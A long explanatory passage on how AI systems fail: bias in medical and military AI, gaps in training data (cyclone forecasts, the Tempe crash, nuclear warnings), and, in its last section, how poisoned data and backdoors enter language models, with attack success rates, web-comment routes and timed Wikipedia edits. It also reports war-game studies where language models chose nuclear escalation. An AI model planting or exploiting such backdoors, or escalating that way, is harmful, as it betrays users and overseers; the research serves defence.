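Members of the same team repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases that doctors had checked (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025, *New Model, Old Risks?*). They found no improvement over GPT-4o and worse results on several measures. GPT-5 rated cases as more urgent for several marginalised groups but recommended fewer advanced tests. It recommended mental health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ descriptions, while GPT-4o had done so in 41 to 73 per cent of cases for comparable groups.

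Other audits have found differences that are harder to explain as bias copied from society. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang et al., 2026) tested seven older models on emergency patients, giving each patient 12 profiles that combined two sexes with six racial groups. On a five-level scale where 1 is the most urgent, GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average of 2.38 and white men 3.05. White men had the lowest priority, alone or tied, in three of the seven models, which is the opposite of the usual disparity in American healthcare. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training after pretraining may have caused this, which would mean that developers introduced one skew while trying to correct another.

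Young and Matthews found much less evidence of bias in November 2026. They tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on six pain cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician. They either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them through a name. After correcting for all 1,386 comparisons, they found no statistically significant differences. On the clinician's cases, they could rule out differences in pain ratings of more than about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. They were less certain about opioids, because some comparisons could not rule out differences of up to 16 percentage points. When they instead corrected within each model, six differences were significant, and in all six the model gave a Black patient a higher pain rating or more opioids than a white man.

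The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. For the same white male reference patient, between 6 and 93 per cent of answers recommended the high opioid dose, depending on the model and its settings.

The audits' results differ partly because they tested different things. Young and Matthews varied only race and sex, whereas the Mount Sinai study also varied income, housing and sexuality. Young and Matthews also mention a triage audit that used patients' actual outcomes and found harmful changes in priority when a case included homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history, but not when it included race, language or insurance. Results also vary by task and model. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025), a study of three Chinese models, Qwen suggested more transfers for uninsured patients and less need for pain medication for women. A hospital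 could not safely assume that a reassuring result about race in pain treatment also applied to homeless patients in triage.

### Bias in military AI

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has examined how similar faults could affect weapons and the software that recommends targets. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) and SIPRI's longer 2025 report, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, trace bias to society and to how the systems are developed and used.

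Bias from society enters a model mainly through the training data, which may contain too few examples of some people and too many of others. Even accurate data can mislead. Suppose two districts each contain 100 fighters, but an army watches the first more closely and finds 60 there and only 20 in the second. Its records will correctly show three times as many known fighters in the first district, and a model trained on those records may treat that district's residents as more suspicious.

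Developers add bias when they choose which signs to look for. A system might treat prepaid phone cards, or groups of men carrying weapons, as signs of an armed group, but in some communities civilians commonly use prepaid phones, and men carry weapons to hunt or celebrate. Experts at a SIPRI workshop discussed a weapon that would hold fire if it detected raised arms, and several pointed out that people in other cultures may surrender with a different gesture.

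Conditions also change while the system is in use. SIPRI notes that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict, so a model based on pre-war data may misjudge who is present. A system that learns from its users' feedback may also reproduce their prejudices.

SIPRI identifies two main ways in which such bias could kill civilians: a system may misidentify them as lawful targets or fail to detect them. A system that estimates the number of civilians from phone activity could make the second error. If its developers calibrated it in a city where 80 per cent of people carry an active phone, it would estimate 50 people when it detected 40 phones. In a poor village where only 20 per cent carry one, 40 phones would mean 200 people, and a commander relying on the estimate would not know about 150 of them. An autonomous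 weapon could act on such an error immediately, while a decision-support system would do harm only if someone accepted its output.

Most of this is inferred from civilian evidence. Blanchard and Bruun describe the harm from biased AI as well documented in civilian life but relatively underexplored in military use. In civilian life, facial recognition has failed more often on darker skin, and recruitment tools have rejected qualified women. Their 2025 report relies on existing literature, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. These sources make it plausible that a targeting system would have unequal error rates, since the same training methods produce them elsewhere, but they cannot show how large the difference is in any system now in service.

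### The comparison with human decisions

People are biased too, as defenders of these systems can point out, and the evidence is strong. Young and Matthews cite a study of white medical students and junior doctors, half of whom accepted myths about how Black and white bodies differ. Those who did gave a Black patient lower pain ratings. Bias in military targeting also predates AI. People and models sometimes share a prejudice. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (2026) found that GPT-5 judged competence from faces in the expected direction 94 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o 88 per cent.

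The reply is right that a model should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, not with a perfect judge. A biased model might still treat patients more equally than the staff of a particular hospital do. To find out, researchers would have to give clinicians and models the same cases and vary the patients' backgrounds in the same ways. Young and Matthews compared each model's answers for different patients but did not test clinicians, so their result cannot show whether the models treat patients more equally than clinicians do.

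Clinicians differ in their prejudices, so a colleague may notice a biased decision and object. A single model repeats its error in every hospital that uses it, and Young and Matthews worry that without such variation nobody will notice. But a model is easier to test. Researchers can show it the same patient with 32 different backgrounds, while a nurse would soon realise that it was a test. This helps only if someone runs the test before the decision window opens, and finding out how clinicians respond to a biased model requires separate experiments.

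### Which remedies work on the output alone

Developers can reduce bias in several ways, but most of them require retraining.

| Remedy | Bias it can reduce | What it requires | Possible if only the output can be changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Too little influence for a small group | Sound examples from the group; retraining | No |
| Adding data | Sampling bias | Collecting examples; retraining | No |
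| Predicting a different outcome | Stand-in bias | New labels; retraining | No |
| Separate thresholds | Scores that are too high or too low for a group by a known amount | A score, the person's group and thresholds worked out beforehand | Yes |
| Removing the background from the input | Reactions to that description | Access to the input; another run | No |

Reweighting makes errors in the small group count for more during training. In the hospital example, counting each of those errors 19 times would give the two groups equal influence. The first model's weighted error would be (2 + 20)/2 = 11 per cent and the second's would be 3 per cent, so training would now select the second. Per 10,000 patients, the second model would make 95 more errors in the large group than the first. Reweighting also multiplies the influence of any wrong labels in the small group, and it cannot help people who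 are absent from the data.

Adding data can fill that gap, but only if the new labels are sound. Aljohani and colleagues added a single phrase to cases of children in an emergency department, for example that the family was uninsured or needed an interpreter, to see whether a model's triage level changed. Qwen2.5-7B changed its level in 16.02 per cent of comparisons, and in 5.27 per cent after fine-tuning on more than 117,000 triage examples. Larger models and models specialised for medicine were not consistently better. But nurses had assigned the triage levels in the fine-tuning examples, so the fine-tuned model could still have learned their prejudices. The test would not detect this if a child's level was already wrong before the phrase was added.

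Setting a separate threshold for each group is the main remedy that works on a finished score. In the spending example, the programme could keep the $7,000 threshold for the first group and lower it to $4,900 for the second, so that both groups would qualify at 7 points of illness. Like the lower cut-off for missed tumours, this takes seconds if someone has already worked out the correction. But it assumes that everyone in the second group has equally poor access to care, so a member who can easily get appointments would qualify with less than 5 points.

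Changing the threshold also cannot add information. If a model gives sick and healthy members of a group similar scores, lowering the threshold will catch more of the sick and raise more false alarms among the healthy. In some cases the user has no score to adjust, such as when a targeting system reports nobody at a location because it did not recognise a person in a wheelchair, or when a language model answers only that a patient needs no scan.

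Users who can still change the input have a few more options. They can tell a language model to ignore a patient's background, but the models Aljohani and colleagues tested still changed their answers when the prompt included such an instruction. They can delete the background and run the case again, although Lee and colleagues warn that sex or race is sometimes medically relevant. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the differences between groups in that study but did not always remove them. It can also change the advice for everyone. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often when Young and Matthews switched on reasoning, so a hospital that did this mid-shift would be using a setting it had not tested.

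### Why one urgent case does not reveal bias

A doctor treating a patient sees only the model's recommendation for that patient, not what it would have recommended for someone else. Running the case again with a different background would take only seconds, but the result would be hard to interpret because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. Young and Matthews cite a test in which a clinical system chose different actions in 8.7 per cent of pairs of runs with an identical prompt. For decisions about caution with controlled drugs, the figure was 17.9 per cent. Researchers call this rate the noise floor, and a difference between groups is evidence of bias only if it exceeds that rate.

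Differences between a few answers can be misleading. One case in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), a test of OpenAI's health service for consumers, was a 23-year-old who needed emergency care for a dangerous complication of diabetes. The service recommended something less urgent in one of eight runs when the patient was white and in four of eight when the patient was Black. If race had no effect, chance alone would still produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

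In the study's overall comparison, the service underestimated urgency for 17.0 per cent of Black patients and 14.3 per cent of white patients. These rates are based on only 16 to 19 errors in each group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with a difference anywhere from about 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore draw no firm conclusion about racial equality. If the true rates were 17.0 and 14.3 per cent, a study of ordinary patients would need about 2,800 from each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

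Larger gaps show up sooner. To distinguish error rates of 2 and 20 per cent with the same reliability, a hospital would need about 45 patients from each group. If the smaller group made up 5 per cent of admissions, the hospital would have to use the model on around 900 patients, which would take six weeks at 20 patients a day. Staff would also have to record each patient's group and later find out the correct answer. A military unit may never learn who was in a building it struck. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that the speed armies want from AI leaves less opportunity to notice bias.

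## Situations missing from the training data

A model's training data may contain no examples of some kinds of cases that arise in use. Developers can give a rare kind of case more weight during training, but only if the data includes some examples of it. This coverage gap is the most extreme form of distribution shift. In milder forms, only the proportions differ. For example, a hospital's patients may be older on average than those in the training records, but the records still include every kind of patient.

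### Why a model answers anyway

A trained model is a formula that turns any input of the right format into an output, without checking whether the training data contained anything similar. A classifier, a model that picks one answer from a fixed list, usually calculates a score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the right answer is not on the list, the probabilities of the wrong answers still add up to 1.

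As an invented example, suppose a vet's classifier tells cats from dogs by weight alone. Training on cats of about 4 kg and dogs of about 20 kg might produce this formula for an animal of m kilograms:

p(dog) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m − 10)/2))

The classifier gives a 4 kg animal a 5 per cent probability of being a dog and a 20 kg animal a 99 per cent probability. For a 200 kg pony, the probability is within 10⁻⁴¹ of 1. The formula bases the probability on how far an animal's weight is from the boundary between cats and dogs. A pony's weight is far over on the dogs' side, so the classifier is most confident about the animal least like those in its training data.

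Some large neural networks give low-confidence answers to unfamiliar inputs, but ordinary training does not require this, because the loss formula has no term for inputs that are absent from the data. Developers can add "other" to the list of possible answers, though the model has to learn that category from examples too. They can also add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but that check will also make errors.

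### Why large datasets still have gaps

If a situation makes up one in 100,000 cases, a training set of 100,000 independent examples contains it once on average. The probability that the set does not contain it at all is

(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.37

If a situation occurs about once in 100,000 cases, developers would need about 300,000 randomly sampled examples to have a 95 per cent chance of including it even once. One example in 300,000 also has very little influence on the average loss, so a model can get it wrong and still fit the data almost perfectly.

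A single situation this rare might not matter much, but there may be many of them. Suppose there are 1,000, each with a frequency of one in 100,000, together making up 1 per cent of all cases. A training set of 100,000 cases would lack about 368 of these situations. If the system handled 100,000 cases a day, about 368 would be of kinds missing from its training data. Testing would hardly reveal the problem. In a test set of 10,000 cases, about 37 would be of these kinds, and even if the model got all 37 wrong, its score would fall by less than 0.4 percentage points.

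These figures assume independent examples, but real data are often far from independent. A car that records ten images a second collects 100,000 in under three hours, but it may pass only a few dozen pedestrians in that time. Weather data have the same problem. The climate scientist Pedram Hassanzadeh told Smart Cities Dive (2026) that AI weather models typically learn from about 40 years of data. Those years provide tens of thousands of snapshots of the atmosphere, but a once-a-century storm still has a 67 per cent chance of appearing in none of them.

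### The missing cyclones

Gaps in real data are hard to study because researchers rarely have the missing cases to test on. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) solved this by creating a gap deliberately. They used the weather model FourCastNet and ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They removed every training sample from 1979 to 2015 in which the air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all storms in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest three of the five categories.

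This removed a quarter of the data, which could have harmed the model by itself. As a control, the researchers made another training set of the same size by removing other samples at random and keeping every strong storm. They also made one set that lacked strong storms only in the Western Pacific and another that lacked them only in the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each of these sets and on the full data, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached roughly Category 5, with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

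The models trained without strong storms failed on all 20. Their forecasts followed a strengthening storm for about a day, then almost stopped intensifying as it approached the limit of the training data. If the forecast began after a storm had already passed that limit, the models predicted that it would weaken. Hurricane Lee in 2023 strengthened by 85 mph in 24 hours, but every forecast from these models showed it weakening at first, with its pressure staying above 980 hectopascals for all five days. Models trained on the full data or the control set predicted its rapid strengthening fairly well, though about a day late. Unlike the extreme answer about the pony, these forecasts were too moderate, so the direction of the error in a coverage gap depends on the model.

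The failed forecasts showed a plausible Category 3 storm, so a forecaster would have seen no sign that they were wrong. The usual quality scores would not have revealed the problem either, because the models predicted global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the others did. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cyclones occupy about 0.5 per cent of the grid points in global climate simulations. If errors were equal everywhere and then doubled at those points, the global average error would rise by only 0.5 per cent.

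#### What transferred between ocean basins

The reduced training set still contained storms outside the tropics with very low pressure, but these did not make up for the missing tropical cyclones because their mechanism is different. Contrasts between warm and cold air drive the storms outside the tropics, while heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, and pressure and wind are related differently in the two.

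Strong tropical cyclones from other oceans partly made up for missing local ones. The models that lacked strong storms in one basin predicted that every test storm there would intensify, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hectopascals. In the Western Pacific, they matched the models trained on the full data for three of the 13 storms. Sun and colleagues found this surprising, because the input implicitly contains the location and a model could have learned that strong storms occur only in certain places. They suggest that the remaining gap may come from the smaller number of strong storms in the training data. The experiment implies that, for weather at least, having no extreme storms on record from one place is less of a problem than having none produced by a particular mechanism.

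The experiment covered one model and one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because they learn in a similar way, but they call this speculation.

#### Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasts

Google DeepMind's newer models look much better. Chalumeau and colleagues tested one of them, FGN, on cyclones from 2025 against the leading European physics-based system, which runs many slightly different simulations to show the range of possible outcomes. FGN predicted the storm's position better for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could compare. It was also better at predicting where the strongest winds and lowest pressures would be, at nearly every forecast length.

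These successes are compatible with the failure that Sun and colleagues found. The large-scale winds that mostly determine a cyclone's path are not rare, so even the FourCastNet models trained without strong storms predicted the tracks well. DeepMind's training data also included the strong storms of the past, so the 2025 comparison measures skill on severe storms in general and cannot show how FGN would handle one stronger than any on record.

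Effects of the training data are more likely to show in the strength of the forecast storms. In the 2025 comparison, FGN and GenCast, another DeepMind model, tended to underestimate the strongest winds at short and medium range, while the physics-based system stayed within 10 per cent of the reference. DeepMind had pretrained both models on ERA5, which understates the peak winds of cyclones. It then fine-tuned them on more accurate data, but the storms they forecast remained close to ERA5 in strength. Chalumeau and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data still influences the models, although their comparison did not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. They also found encouraging evidence that the models had learned some physics. Once the researchers allowed for the understated strength, the models reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure in the more accurate data.

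Other tests found that average scores had hidden AI models' weaknesses in predicting rare events. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Huawei's Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse for storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues, which found that physics-based models outperformed AI models on record-breaking extremes.

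Developers can also use physics to simulate the missing situations. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) in a weather model until the simulated storm turned towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. They produced similar storms from four other hurricanes and suggest using such cases as training data. Developers would have to train on these cases well before a storm formed. Training one of the FourCastNet models took about seven days on four processors, while Hurricane Lee intensified rapidly in one day.

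### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's recordings to reconstruct what the software did. The timeline below follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected her. Most of the later classifications came from lidar, a laser scanner.

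| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
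| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The human operator takes the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph. The software had detected her for 5.6 seconds without once classifying her as a pedestrian.

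The repeated changes of classification did more damage than any single wrong one. Software needs at least two positions to work out which way an object is moving. Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed, so it repeatedly treated the woman as a new object with no known direction. It then assumed that she was stationary or that she would follow the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

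The car had time to stop. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It covered that distance in 2.1 seconds at its original speed, so it had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before the collision. At that point, the software still predicted a bicycle moving along the next lane.

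#### Which part was a data gap

Much of the failure came from design decisions. Engineers had written the rule that discarded earlier positions and the rule that delayed braking for a second to guard against false alarms. When the software calculated that maximum braking could no longer prevent a collision, another rule stopped it from braking hard to soften the impact. The software could assign the goal of crossing the road only to pedestrians near a crossing. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the radars might interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

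The wrong classifications may have come from the training data. A person walking beside a bicycle, seen from the side and at night, resembles both a pedestrian and a cyclist, and a classifier trained on few such examples could easily switch between classifications. But the NTSB did not trace the error to the training data, so this is an inference.

Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing the road away from crossings. The company used motorised dummies to train them for such encounters. A recording becomes training data only when someone selects it and, for a classifier, labels it. If the classifier had too few examples of such pedestrians, Uber had probably recorded suitable ones without using them.

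Correcting either fault might have prevented the crash. If the classifier had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian, the software could have predicted her path from her movement, even without a rule about crossing. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it could have calculated her direction despite the wrong classifications. A classifier will always make some errors on unfamiliar cases, so the rules that act on its output should not depend on the classification staying the same.

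The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, because she had been looking down towards her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed nine months later. By then it had changed all these rules and left Volvo's braking system on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. The rule changes alone do not explain the correct classification, so Uber may also have retrained the classifier.

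### Nuclear warning and simulated attacks

Uber could have collected more examples of people crossing the road, but nobody can collect recordings of a nuclear missile attack, because none has ever happened. Missile tests and space launches show what a rocket looks like to a satellite. They don't show what a whole attack would look like, including how many missiles an enemy would launch, from where, and with what decoys or jamming. A developer who wanted to train a model to recognise an attack would have to simulate one.

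A simulated hurricane is more trustworthy than a simulated attack because meteorologists can compare their simulations with real hurricanes. A simulated attack contains its designers' assumptions about an enemy, and a model trained on it learns these assumptions. Testing the model on more simulations would confirm that it had learned these assumptions but give little evidence of how it would perform in a real attack.

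False alarms, by contrast, have happened. In 1979, an exercise scenario in an American warning computer appeared on screens as a real Soviet attack. In 1983, a Soviet system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, as Luisa Rodriguez recounts in the introduction to an interview with the military analyst Paul Scharre. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm, partly because a first strike with so few missiles made no sense. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

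#### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Suppose the probability of an attack on any given day is one in a million. A warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and on a day without an attack it has a one in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm, which works out at one every 27 years. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

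That is about 1 per cent. In 100 million such days there would be 99 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows which ones matter. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would hardly change the probability that an alarm is real, but cutting false alarms to one in a million would raise it to about 50 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent would require a false alarm rate of about one in nine million. No test under real conditions could establish a rate that low, because 95 per cent confidence would require roughly 75,000 years without a false alarm. The most important gap in the data may therefore be harmless peacetime events, like the sunlight of 1983, that nobody thought to include.

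The probability of an attack before the alarm matters just as much. If it rose to one in 1,000 during a crisis, the same alarm would be real about 91 per cent of the time. A developer training a model on simulations might make half of them attacks in order to have enough examples. With the same error rates, an alarm in the training data would be real 99.99 per cent of the time, and the model could report that figure for an alarm that had only a 1 per cent chance of being real. As with the missed tumours, correcting the output takes seconds, but only if someone knows the proportion of attacks in the training data and can estimate the real probability of an attack.

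Suppose a radar with the same error rates confirmed the satellite's warning. If the two made their errors independently, the probability that the attack was real would rise from 1 to 99 per cent. If the radar also gave a false alarm in half the cases where the satellite did, the probability would rise only to about 2 per cent. Two models trained on the same simulated attacks might well share their errors in this way.

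#### What is known and what is conjecture

Little information about AI in nuclear command systems is public. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that integrating AI into US nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to other uses, such as planning and intelligence analysis. They mention work on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. They also note that China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

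Neither point shows whether any country uses a trained model to judge if a warning is real. Predictions about how such a model would fail, including the argument above about simulated attacks, are conjecture based on other fields. It is also conjecture to apply some alarming war-game results to missile warnings. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. The models chose moves in these crises but did not have to detect missiles, and the study is not evidence that any government has given a language model such a role.

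### The dispute over novelty

Petrov had no earlier attack to learn from either, but he could reason about what a real one would look like. Scharre argued in 2025 that AI cannot adapt to novelty in this way. If that is true of all AI, only a new kind of system could be safe to rely on in an unprecedented situation.

The ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small computer games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the test appeared in March 2026. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with software written for that game, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one.

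The scoring squares the ratio of a human player's actions to the model's, so a model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1 per cent for that level. Even allowing for this strict scoring, the early results were very poor. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43 per cent for the better of the two models it covers. According to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the record for a general-purpose language model was 1.5 per cent until GPT-5.6 reached 7.8 per cent in July. So when Scharre and Depp reaffirmed their support for human control of nuclear weapons in June, the test results supported Scharre's claim about novelty.

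The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported in July that Opus 5 had scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported far higher scores in September. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 per cent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The same month, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize figures that included its score on the standard setup.

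| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With the developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The last column shows results when it could also keep its internal reasoning from one step to the next. With both, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. The claim that AI in general cannot adapt to novelty is now wrong.

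The result may not extend far beyond the test. OpenAI and Anthropic developed their newest models after the test's format was public, so they could have trained them on similar games. That would make the games less novel than they were in March. The Decoder describes a private test of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning in which Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and clear goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

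The results also come from a general model, GPT-6 Astra, which can try an action, observe the result, write down a rule and revise it. Uber's classifier and the FourCastNet models could do none of this. They calculated an output from each input with fixed weights, so extra time would not have improved the output. For such models, Scharre's claim still fits the evidence well, apart from the limited transfer between ocean basins.

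Replacing them with general models would not solve the problem in every urgent case. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions but not thinking time, so a high score does not show that a model can adapt within two seconds. Long reasoning may not be the main obstacle, since GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent with reasoning effort set to "none", provided it had the extra memory features. But it could still explore during the test. A car cannot steer towards a strange object to see how the object reacts, and a warning centre cannot launch a missile to test its theory about an alarm.

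Military competition could also push armies towards less adaptable AI systems. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre described an incentive to make ever faster decisions and asked how a country should respond to an opponent whose machines decide quickly but badly. A fast classifier would suit that kind of competition better than a model that takes time to reason.

With several minutes to decide, a general model might infer, as Petrov did, that five missiles are too few for a first strike. It would be hard to test this with Petrov's case because the model's pretraining text almost certainly contains the story and its ending.

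## How poisoned data enters a training set and what it does

An attacker who poisons training data can choose examples that do a great deal of harm in small numbers, whereas accidental faults occur regardless of the harm they do. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's computers, because the developer trains the model on the planted examples. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the training procedure and passes on a finished model.

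### General damage, false beliefs and backdoors

The crudest aim of poisoning is to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compared language models trained on partly corrupted text with models of the same size trained on clean text. Models trained on more corrupted text were worse at predicting clean text. Developers would probably notice severe damage of this kind because they test a model's general quality before release.

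A more selective attacker changes what a model says about one subject, such as the safety of a vaccine. The model answers other questions as before, but anyone who asks about that subject may get a false answer.

A backdoor is an even narrower attack, in which the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker wanted. Fendley and colleagues trace the first demonstration in deep neural networks to 2017, when researchers added stickers to stop signs in the training images so that a model would misread signs with those stickers. Because these stickers were in the training data, they changed the model's weights, unlike the stickers that Whitty describes.

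Backdoors can leave ordinary performance almost unchanged. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested simple classifiers on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. The attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which a poisoned model does what the attacker wanted, was between 97 and 100 per cent. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, when a fifth of the training data was poisoned. On the digits, it changed by at most about one point.

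If no clean example contains the trigger, a model can get a low loss on both clean and poisoned examples by learning the planted answers for inputs with the trigger and the right answers for all other inputs. Its score on a test set without the trigger will then be much the same as without the poisoning. Checking the labels may not help either, because Fendley and colleagues describe "clean-label" attacks, in which a human checker would accept the label of every poisoned example as correct.

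### From a web page to the training data

Anyone can publish text on the web, but planted text reaches a model only if a crawler, a program that downloads pages, saves it and the developer's filters keep it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this would happen to comments an attacker posted under articles and blog entries. To avoid harming real websites, they worked with saved pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. They replaced existing comments with their own and ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open dataset.

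Comments appeared on 3.4 per cent of the 181,857 pages they scanned. When software converted the pages to plain text, 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived. The filters for form, language and quality then kept 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages. Multiplying the three gives the share of crawled pages that could carry a planted comment into training:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13 per cent

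That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067 per cent. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try posting on roughly 190,000 pages. The real figure could be higher, because some sites with comments block automated posting, and other developers use different filters.

Most of the losses occurred at the filters, which removed pages that were too short, too repetitive, in another language or badly written, regardless of who had commented on them. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often than those with an attacker's comments, at 7.2 per cent, because the filters were not detecting the attack.

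Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found that this text does not reach the training data. A page's stored code contains only an empty slot for the advertisement, which a script fetches when someone opens the page. Common Crawl saves pages without running such scripts, so its copies lack the advertisements. Even when a crawler runs them, the main content of an advertisement does not end up in the plain text extracted from the page.

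Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims, which read like ordinary prose.

#### Why correcting the page can come too late

Developers train models on full copies of Wikipedia, made on fixed dates, rather than on the live site. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that a copy preserves whatever an article contained at the moment of copying. Volunteers reverse much of the vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but if Wikipedia copies an article before they remove a false sentence, the correction will appear only in the next copy, and anyone who uses the old copy, even years later, will train on the false sentence.

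The copying of Wikipedia followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time an edit to come just before it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that false edits to 6.5 per cent of English articles could have entered a copy this way. They expected editing limits and account blocks to keep any real attack well below that level. The estimate was higher for 22 of the 35 other language editions they examined, and reached 25.3 per cent for one. They worked entirely from Wikipedia's records and made no edits.

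Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and apply the corrections editors make in the meantime. Editors reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so this would cut the remaining vandalism to a fifth, though the data would be slightly older.

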